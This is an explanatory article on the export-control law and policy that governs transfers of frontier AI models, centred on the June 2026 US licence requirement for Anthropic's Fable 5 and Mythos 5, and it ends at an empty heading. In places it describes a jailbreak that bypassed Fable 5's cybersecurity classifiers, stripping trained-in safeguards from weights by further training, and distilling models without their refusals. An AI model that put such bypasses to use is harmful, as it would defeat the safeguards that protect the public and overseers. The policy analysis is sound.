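# Licensed and unauthorised transfer of frontier AI models and their capabilities

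## What is transferred, and who can permit it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Some can now find unknown flaws in software and write code that exploits them, and governments have begun to treat access to such models as a matter of national security. In an authorised transfer, the developer agrees to provide the model, access to it, or some other part of its capability, and the government with authority over the transfer permits it. In an unauthorised transfer, someone acquires any of these without a permission that the developer or the law requires, through theft, a leak, misuse of an account or prohibited copying. Governments handle authorised transfers mostly through licences and lists of approved users, and rely on security measures to prevent unauthorised ones.

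The main case began on 9 June 2026, when the American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model with safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, its restricted counterpart. Three days later the US Commerce Department placed both under a licence requirement, which barred Anthropic from providing them to any foreign person without government approval. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the EAR cover intangible technology as well as physical goods, and that BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect.

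### One model under two names

According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model with different safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with prohibited tasks. Fable 5's main filters are classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model through its answers. When a classifier is triggered, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously, so they also catch harmless requests. More than 95% of early Fable sessions never triggered a classifier, and in those sessions the public effectively had Mythos 5.

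Anthropic released Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity filters, first to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. These organisations are trusted partners, which may use a restricted model before its public release or without one. Anthropic also planned a programme for biologists with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cybersecurity filters still on, so permission can be limited to a partner's field. The arrangement continued after the June dispute. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that Fable 5.1 later became generally available while Mythos 5.1 stayed with vetted partners.

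Comparing Mythos 5 with Fable 5 comes close to isolating the effect of permission. An approved partner using Mythos 5 has roughly the access an attacker would have after defeating Fable 5's cybersecurity filters. The model is the same, it runs on the provider's side in both cases, and Anthropic keeps both users' traffic for 30 days. The difference is that someone has checked who the partner is and what it wants the model for, and this check replaces the safeguards removed from the model.

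### Four things that can move

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a private copy. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at the think tank RAND, 2026) describes a stolen weight file as an immediate, deployable capability, because the new holder can run the model, or alter it by further training, without doing any research of its own.

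Only some safeguards transfer with a model's weights. Any caution the developer trained into the model is part of the weights, but classifiers and monitoring are separate systems that the recipient would have to rebuild. The trained-in caution is also fragile. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, warns that developers cannot recall a model once they have published its weights, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use it where nobody is monitoring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also warns that the spread is irreversible. Both documents concern weights that anyone may download, but a licensed recipient or a thief with a single copy can remove safeguards in the same way, through further training. A licensed recipient may have promised not to do so, but that promise does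 not make removal technically harder.

Hosted access is the use of a model that stays on the provider's servers, through an app or a programming interface. The user sends requests and gets answers but never possesses the model. All the safeguards stand between the user and the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists several layers: training that makes the model decline dangerous requests, classifiers that act during a conversation, and later analysis of patterns of misuse. A provider can also repair the safeguards after a failure or withdraw the model altogether, neither of which is possible with a copy of the weights on someone else's machines. When researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's filters, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also withdrew the model within hours of the government's order on 12 June.

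Safeguards on hosted models sometimes fail. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak bypasses a wide range of them. An external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule them out completely. Hosted access therefore gives the provider a chance to notice misuse and respond, but no guarantee of preventing it.

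An individual output is a single product of the model, such as an answer, a program or a protein design. It does not let the recipient produce more, but it is permanent. Working exploit code still runs after the provider has closed the account, and it runs for anyone who receives a copy. Safeguards act before an output leaves the server and do not apply afterwards.

Distillation is the training of one model on a large number of outputs from a stronger one, which copies some of the stronger model's capability without its weights. Anthropic reports large-scale attempts to distil its models for competitors in authoritarian countries, and warns that others could release the resulting near-frontier capabilities without appropriate safeguards. The original model's safeguards may not carry over to the copy, because its classifiers are not part of its outputs and whoever trains the copy can leave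 refusals out of the training data.

Know-how is the knowledge needed to build a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call its most valuable part "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems during initial training, in the cheaper refinements that follow, or when the finished model is run. For language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better methods together halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. One example they give is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which refines a model using people's judgements of its answers. A rival that obtained this method before it was published could have used it to improve every model it later trained, but would not have gained a working model.

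A recipient of know-how needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to make much use of it, though it can also sell the knowledge to someone who has them. Know-how is harder to contain than weights, which can be kept on a few guarded servers, because people can pass on an insight in conversation or glimpse it on a screen. It also comes with no safeguards, because there is no model yet to apply them to, and whoever builds the new model decides which to add.

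The four can also be converted into one another, up to a point. A holder of weights can produce unlimited outputs and offer hosted access to anyone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. Customers with hosted access can collect outputs and try distillation. Permission to receive one thing may therefore give the recipient another that nobody considered, which is a reason to look closely at what a given permission covers.

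### Three kinds of permission

The first source of permission is the developer's contract. Under Anthropic's Usage Policy, users agree not to use its Claude models in certain risky ways, as a federal court recorded in the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. Such a contract binds only the people who accepted it, so it does not bind someone who steals a model.

A government licence comes from the state with legal authority over the transfer. Most software needs no licence, so the government permits its transfer simply by not forbidding it. This was true of Fable 5 for its first three days. Where a licence is required, the government can approve a transaction or exempt particular recipients. Commerce chose exemption for Mythos 5 on 26 June. Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to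 provide the model to listed organisations and their foreign staff, or to its own foreign staff. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

Officials can also influence a release when no licence is required. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asks developers to give the government 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as voluntary oversight that stops short of formal licensing. Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) that the government also asked OpenAI in June to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Such a request has a similar effect to a licence requirement, but a company that ignored it would not be breaking export law.

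Finally, a government can decide to use a model itself. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, which the Congressional Research Service also discusses, directs the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The government is then the customer and also decides whether its own use is acceptable, whereas a licensing office judges someone else's intended use.

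The grid below gives an example of each form of transfer under each kind of permission.

| What moves | Developer's contract | Government licence | Government's own decision to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, offers the weights of its R1 model for download | A US rule of January 2025 under which exports of some unpublished weights needed a licence (not enforced) | The Pentagon uses Claude Gov on partners' platforms (nearest case) |
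| Hosted access | Anthropic opens Fable 5 to the public | Commerce exempts listed users of Mythos 5 | The National Security Agency uses Mythos Preview |
| Individual outputs | The payments company Stripe has Fable 5 convert a 50-million-line codebase | A licence to send model-written exploit code abroad (hypothetical) | An agency repairs a flaw that a model found (hypothetical) |
| Know-how | An engineer learns a training method under an employment contract | A licence to show controlled technology to a foreign engineer in the United States | Federal evaluators work beside Anthropic's technical staff (promised in June 2026) |

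Some cells in this table have less support than others. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 placed an export control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models, according to Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025). The Trump administration has a policy of not enforcing it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Claude Gov is a family of models for national security users, with different safeguards from the civilian version. It belongs near the weights row because the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model once deployed, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) recounts, though this falls well short of the government holding the weights. For model-written code, Rozenshtein thinks the EAR's definition of "technology" arguably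 covers some dangerous outputs, but the question is unsettled.

### Permission from one party and refusal from another

Because the three permissions come from different parties, a transfer can have one without another. On 12 June, Anthropic was willing to serve its foreign customers, but the government forbade it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the company disagreed with the order but complied. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American users, whom the order did not target.

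The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models but could not get the company to agree on terms. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and the building of autonomous weapons, while the department wanted wording that would permit "all lawful uses". President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February and March 2026, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

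Even then, the government did not act consistently. By April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Other agencies were asking the White House budget office whether they could use it too, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

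The end of the export controls did not settle the government's position as a customer either. In August the California court ruled against a designation under one statute, and in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld another under a different statute. Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the case was still open in November, as Krumins and Ligon note in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). By the autumn, a company abroad could use Fable 5 freely, while an American contractor that relied on it for federal work risked breaching its contract.

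A foreign intelligence service that steals a model's weights and uses them is the clearest case of official use without an authorised transfer. Its own government has decided to use the model, but the service has no contract with the developer and no licence from the state where the developer operates.

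## When providing a model counts as an export

A transfer of an AI model is unauthorised only if the law required government permission for it, and US export law requires permission for fewer transfers than the events of June 2026 suggest. Everyone agrees that sending model weights abroad is an export. Answering a foreign user's prompt probably is not an export of the model, although the Commerce Department's June order treated it as one. The answers are harder to classify, because some may themselves be controlled information.

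### The test, step by step

An exporter has to work out whether the item is controlled, whether providing it counts as an export or a release, who will receive it, what the recipient will use it for, and whether an exception applies.

BIS gives sensitive goods, software and technology a classification number on its Commerce Control List, and the entry under that number determines which destinations require a licence. Most other items can go to most places without one. *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Pentagon's export-control agency, DTSA, gives the legal definition of "technology" as "Information necessary for the 'development,' 'production,' 'use,' operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul, or refurbishing" of an item. This information can take any form, including a blueprint or a conversation.

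The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) counts "An actual shipment or transmission out of the United States" as an export. It also counts releasing or transferring "'technology' or source code (but not object code)" to a foreign person inside the United States, which is called a deemed export. Source code is the text that programmers write, and object code is the form that a machine runs.

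Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), technology or source code is released when a foreign person's visual or other inspection of an item "reveals" it, or when someone shares it with a foreign person in speech or writing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts BIS's 2016 explanation that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely potential access is not one either. Someone who uses a password or similar "access information" to cause a release, even only to themselves, needs the same authorisation as an exporter would.

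Weights are hard to classify under this scheme. In 2025 BIS described AI models as software programs but listed their weights as technology. If weights are technology, giving a foreign engineer in the United States access to the file can be a deemed export. The deemed export rule excludes object code, so it arguably does not cover weights if they are software in machine-readable form. Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both treat weights as technology, which is probably the safer assumption for a developer.

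For an actual export, the exporter considers the destination country and the person or company receiving the item. A deemed export counts as an export to the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The deemed export rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or people with the legal status of "protected individuals", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*.

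An item that would otherwise need no licence can require one because of its intended use. BIS can also impose a licence requirement by sending a company what lawyers call an is-informed letter. The June letter to Anthropic cited a section on military-intelligence uses by a defined group of countries, including China and Russia, but it covered foreign nationals of every country. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models would serve. A more basic difficulty is that a letter can require a licence only for an export, a re-export or a transfer, so Commerce has to show that one of these would occur.

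Finally, some transfers need no licence. Information that counts as published is outside the EAR altogether. Licence exceptions are narrower, and let an exporter go ahead without applying for one if it meets stated conditions.

### Weights on the control list

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created list entry 4E091 for model weights. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations, including any later fine-tuning. BIS used computing power as a proxy for capability, and chose a level above the models that foreign suppliers already offered. The threshold could also rise, because the entry left out any model trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best published model. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a model weaker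 than one they could download.

Control 4E091 also covered weights produced in foreign data centres that ran on chips or servers subject to certain US controls. American cloud providers were separately warned to be suspicious when the US subsidiary of a company from a non-allied country wanted to train a model of this size, since the finished weights might then go to the parent.

BIS was worried mainly about what could happen after an authorised export. A single diversion might give a terrorist organisation permanent access to all of a model's capabilities, and a thief can copy weights anywhere in the world instantly. BIS saw some risk of theft or diversion even when the recipient was a vetted company in an allied country with robust export controls. It therefore made the licence requirement worldwide and imposed conditions on lawful recipients to help keep the weights from being stolen or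 diverted.

In practice the treatment depended heavily on where a company had its headquarters. A licence exception covered companies based in 18 allies and partners, among them Canada, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the EU. They could receive weights at sites almost anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. A company based elsewhere could not use the exception even for a data centre in London. BIS would review its application under a presumption of denial, while applications for the allied destinations enjoyed a presumption of approval. (One passage of the explanatory text applies the presumption of denial to every application, but the regulation itself does not.)

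The exception required the exporter to ensure that the weights would be stored in a facility that met three paragraphs of BIS's data-centre guidelines, with a compliance date of 15 January 2026. This security condition covered the recipient's building and systems, and it applied to allies too.

The rule did not require licences for deemed exports to permanent, regular employees of companies based in the United States or an allied country, so a foreign researcher on the staff of an American developer could continue working with the weights. It also placed "no new restrictions" on apps and programming interfaces. BIS explained that controlling the location of weights would allow people around the world to keep using even the most advanced models.

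Some accounts say the rule was rescinded and others say it is only unenforced, mostly because of timing. In May 2025 BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its staff not to enforce it, but it did not complete the rulemaking that a rescission needs. A year later the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, although Commerce was operating as if it were not. 4E091 was still in the Code of Federal Regulations when Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay described the rule as already rescinded in June 2026.

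The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this removed 4E091, the export control entry for model weights, and notes that two surviving parts of the old rule concern chips. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS also removed the provision on weights trained abroad and the exception for allies.

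Entry 4E091 would have been of little use to Commerce in June anyway. In practice, the order mainly affected foreign customers of a hosted model and Anthropic's foreign staff, and 4E091 had left both largely unrestricted. Commerce used a letter to go further than that entry, which was the only rule that had ever listed model weights.

### Does answering a prompt export the model?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long treated cloud computing as a service outside export control. In a January 2009 advisory opinion on grid and cloud computing, it concluded that supplying computing capacity is not subject to the EAR because the provider does not ship or transmit any controlled commodity, software or technology to the user. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) adds that the provider is generally not the exporter of data that customers themselves store and retrieve. A second BIS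 opinion, in 2011, found that the provider's foreign IT administrators did not need deemed-export licences.

The third opinion, from November 2014, is the closest to hosted AI. A company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about online shops whose customers use a full-featured application in the cloud without downloading it. BIS extended its 2009 reasoning to these shops. Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* presents this opinion as the final piece of guidance on how software companies can serve customers abroad without triggering a licence requirement.

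A person using Fable 5 is in much the same position as a customer of one of those shops. Under the view BIS gave in 2014, it does not matter whether the user is in Toronto or is a Canadian citizen living in Texas, since neither receives any weights, architecture or source code. The obvious weakness is that BIS was considering ordinary business software. Advisory opinions are also only guidance, and BIS can change its view if it explains why and stays within its statute.

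Commerce's best reply would probably start from distillation. If a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's capability by training on its answers, access may in effect reveal the technology, even though the laboratory never sees the weights.

The Harvard Law Review essay argues, by analogy with object code, that the possibility of distillation should not turn access to a model into a release. Giving object code to a foreign person in the United States is not a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it, laboriously and imperfectly.

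The comparison between hosted models and object code is good but not conclusive, because the regulation expressly excludes object code from the deemed-export rule and has no such wording for hosted models. The exclusion also does not cover sending a controlled program abroad, which is an export whatever form the code takes. The distillation argument has a worse problem. Distillation takes a very large number of answers, so the argument supports at most controls on bulk querying and does not obviously apply to someone who asks Fable 5 to fix a spreadsheet. Even successful distillation produces a new set of weights that imitates the original, and it is hard to say which controlled information the original developer revealed.

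Other powers would fit a service more naturally. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, but they rest on a different statute, which protects the exchange of "informational materials" and gives the Treasury no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. The GAO decision notes that the export statute also allows control of certain high-risk activities by US persons. Such activities need not involve an item crossing a border. The June letter, as the Harvard essay describes it, did not use this power, but referred to "sending or taking" the models out of the country and to their "release" to foreign nationals.

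The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that access to a hosted model is not a release. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Legion's position on hosted access was the stronger one under the published rules and opinions.

### Answers as controlled technology

Hosted models could also come under export law through their answers, which do reach the user. Information necessary to develop or produce a controlled item may be "technology" whether a person or a machine composed it.

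Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* regards this as clear under existing law and extends it to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's controls on military items. The ITAR cover "technical data", meaning information needed to design, develop, produce or operate a defence article. The Law Reform Institute tested publicly available models from four leading American developers with the help of a specialist in these classifications. Each model answered plain questions, without jailbreaks, with information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category of weapon or military equipment. The testers did not build anything to check that the answers were right, so the test does not show how useful the information would be.

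On this analysis, the company that runs the model is the exporter. The EAR define an exporter as the person in the United States with authority to determine and control the sending of items out of the country, and a developer decides who gets access and what filters apply. Civil liability for export violations does not depend on fault, so a developer would not automatically escape responsibility because a user tricked the model.

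The exclusion for published information will cover many of a model's answers, since models learn largely from public text. But a model can also combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, and giving an answer to one customer does not count as publishing it.

Developers would find it extremely difficult to comply. Classifying a single technical document can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can fake. The same information might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. The Just Security article concludes that developers cannot make these decisions reliably in real time, and that blocking everything doubtful would ruin the models for ordinary engineering and research. It calls for the government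 to issue guidance and set stricter expectations in the most sensitive fields.

This legal theory is stronger than the claim that access exports the model, but it supports a much narrower control. It would justify requiring a licence for particular answers, or perhaps for a model with no working filters in a dangerous field. The June letter named the two models and did not mention particular outputs. Answers a model has not yet given are also hard to distinguish from potential access, which BIS has said is not a release. Rozenshtein makes a similar point. Because it is far from clear that remote use is an export, he thinks the government would need a preventive justification for a blanket ban, namely that Anthropic's filters did not work well enough to stop the dangerous answers.

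### What Congress and BIS have done about remote access

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. Rozenshtein describes the bill as extending export jurisdiction to foreign persons' remote use of controlled US technology. He reads its passage as a sign that the House did not think existing law went that far. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had pressed for the bill, which had not become law by mid-November. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

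The bill would probably matter less for hosted models than its name suggests. It would let BIS require licences for remote access, but only to *controlled* technology, and since 19 November no entry on the control list has named model weights. On Rozenshtein's description, a Canadian's use of Fable 5 would therefore still need no licence unless BIS created a new entry or wrote another letter. The bill would give such a letter a much stronger legal basis.

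BIS acted on remote access to chips without waiting for Congress. Its November rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre that will supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The rule applies to data centre operators as well as chip sellers. WilmerHale calls the rule a significant exception to the 2009 guidance and doubts whether BIS has statutory authority for all of it. BIS also maintains that some of these arrangements were already unlawful. Since October 2023 its rules had restricted sending chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that BIS now reads those words to include renting out the chips' computing power.

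This weakens any argument that BIS is committed to leaving cloud services unregulated, but it does not make a prompt an export. The November rule depends on the export of the chips and restricts what their holder may do with them. When a model runs in Virginia on chips that never left the country, there is no comparable export to which BIS could attach a condition.

### Four cases

A French engineer who works on model weights at a developer's San Francisco office is outside the deemed-export rule if she holds a green card. If she is on a work visa, letting her inspect the weights is probably a release of technology to France, but that alone does not mean her employer needs a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule exempted people in her position, and there is now no control-list entry for weights. Under a 2023 opinion in the Bureau of Industry and Security's published list, a company that holds technology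 under licence needs no additional deemed-export authorisation to release it to permanent, regular employees in the United States. Yet the June letter stopped Anthropic's foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

An engineer who can start a job on the servers but cannot open or copy the weight file has only potential access to the weights, which BIS does not regard as a release. She may still obtain controlled information by asking an internal model that lacks the public version's safeguards. The Just Security article recommends the controls that universities and defence contractors already use for such risks, including logging, staff screening and limits on who can use each system.

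A user in Canada who sends a prompt receives an answer but no part of the model. Under the 2009 and 2014 opinions, the developer does not export anything by running the model for that user. If the answer amounts to controlled technology, sending it is an export to Canada, which needs no licence for many items. The June order still cut off access for this user and everyone else.

Copying weights from the United States to a server in the Netherlands is an export, even if the developer owns the server and no Dutch citizen opens the file. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, an American or Dutch company could have received the weights without a licence if the facility met the security conditions. The rule and those conditions are now gone, and the developer generally needs no licence unless BIS has sent it a letter or another control applies. There is currently no standing licence requirement written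 for this kind of transfer, although it is the one that most clearly counts as an export and gives the recipient the most. The hosted access that Commerce stopped in June gives the recipient far less and is much harder to call an export.

A thief who takes the weights abroad also exports them, because the definition covers taking an item out of the United States "in any manner". A thief who gets in with a stolen password may separately cause a release. The thief breaks export law as well as the law against theft only if the export needed a licence, which a thief would not have. While 4E091 was legally in effect, the export needed one. Since its removal, a licence is needed only if the destination, the recipient or the intended use requires one for some other reason, as delivery to Chinese military intelligence very likely would.

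In this last case, the developer has probably not exported anything. The EAR's definition of an exporter assumes someone with authority over the sending, which the thief lacks, and the developer did not choose to send the weights. Export law can punish a thief who is caught, but it protects weights mainly through the conditions it places on licence applicants, and there are currently few such conditions.

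### China, the EU and the Wassenaar Arrangement

China has proposed an explicit answer to the question that American law leaves open. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. So a Chinese developer could serve a customer in Brazil from Shanghai, but might need approval to run the same model on a server in São Paulo. The AI Diffusion Rule drew a similar line in 2025. Until China's list is final, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

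European law has no counterpart to 4E091. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 states coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods, has not listed model weights as such, and the EU's common list did not include them as of its September 2025 update. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation lets national authorities require a licence for an unlisted item in some circumstances, such as when it is meant for weapons of mass destruction or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Its definition of an export includes making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU. If the EU listed weights, its courts might have to decide whether a hosted model has been "made available" to a user who can run but not download it.

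## How the United States licensed access to frontier models in 2026

The US government restricted new models from two companies in June 2026. The Commerce Department placed a licence requirement on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and threatened criminal penalties for violating it. White House officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. In both cases, officials gained a say over who could use a hosted model but had published no standard for deciding.

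### Partner lists before the executive order

Officials were already approving users in the spring, although no rule required their approval. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April to 12 American technology and financial firms and then, after consulting security agencies, to about 40 more US software companies. It later gave the government a list of 111 other organisations to be given access, many of them overseas. The administration approved the list, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more.

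One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company once the government asked. Still, the longer list damaged trust, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes a related concern about Chinese access to Mythos, but it was unclear which organisation had gained access, or how.

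No licence requirement applied to Mythos Preview, so Anthropic could legally add customers. Officials had approved the first customer list, however, and evidently expected it to be a limit.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers.

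The director of the NSA sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the director of CISA. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets this threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality and insider risk. The developer and the government then jointly choose which trusted partners get early access.

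The order places the government's 30-day period before release to "other trusted partners", though press accounts often describe it as a wait before public release. The order doesn't state how long those partners' early access lasts, so it would allow a covered model to reach the public well after the 30 days. The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous in biology but unremarkable at hacking would fall outside it.

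Clause 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only what officials may do under section 3, and section 5 expressly preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department relied on one of those laws, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, when it acted ten days later. Critics have since cited clause 3(c) against the department. Its letter fitted badly with a voluntary framework, but it probably did not breach the order.

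### The letter of 12 June

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy was also worried about the cyber capabilities of other laboratories' frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

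Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and allowed 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not explain. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m. (Some later accounts treat the 90 minutes as the time allowed for complying with the letter, but the deadline came in the earlier call.)

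Mayer Brown describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, the provision on military intelligence, lets BIS require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. An export-control expert quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* believed that Commerce had never before used its power under section 4817(b)(1).

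Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce had often used such letters to require licences for semiconductor exports to particular Chinese parties that might be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction. The June letter instead covered every foreign person.

The licence requirement applied to sending either model out of the United States, moving it between foreign countries, transferring it within a foreign country, or releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. Anthropic could apply for individual licences through the BIS website, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it in another letter.

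### Two accounts of the bypass

The government's case concerned both the model and the company. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei had refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Sacks said the government had imposed the export control reluctantly and denied any link to the Pentagon's dispute with the company. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", and several sources said the government had told the company that this release would be the first test of the new executive order. They also said the jailbreak gave access to the full cyber capabilities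 of the restricted model.

Anthropic describes the finding as much less serious. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to demonstrate how a flaw could be exploited. When Anthropic tested other models on the same material, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the demonstration could reproduce it. The company regards this as routine defensive work that its filters had blocked only as a precaution.

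Anthropic's sources also dispute that the company refused to cooperate. They told Fox Business that it never declined to fix anything and that the first call contained a demand but no details. A source told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government of the release date several times before the launch and met no objection. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment. The two sides also disagree about whether officials could reach Amodei on the Friday.

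The public evidence favours Anthropic on the technical point. The company named the models that could do the same thing, while the government has published no test results. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the response was out of line with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. Researchers at Commerce's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic's announcement, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If a Chinese developer's model could produce the same results, withholding Fable 5 denied Chinese military intelligence little, at least as far as this finding goes.

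The government's better argument is that one bypass gave some reason to suspect the filters had other weaknesses. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so the filters are most of what keeps the public from using its hacking abilities, and a wrong guess about them could have caused serious harm. This might justify pausing Fable 5 while evaluators tested it. It does not explain why Commerce also cut off Mythos 5, whose approved users were already working without the cybersecurity filters. The quarrel over foreign partners better explains that part of the letter.

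Nearly all the testimony about 12 June comes from unnamed people on one side or the other, so it is harder to judge who behaved unreasonably that day.

### The exemption and the withdrawal

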